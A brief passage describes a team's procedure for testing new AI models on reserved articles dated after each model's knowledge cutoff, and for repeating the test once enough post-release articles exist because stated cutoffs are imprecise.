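When a new model comes out, the team tests it on the reserved articles dated after its knowledge cutoff and moves the older ones to the ordinary test set. The reserve will often contain suitable articles at release, but stated cutoffs are imprecise, so the team should repeat the test once it has enough articles from after the release date.
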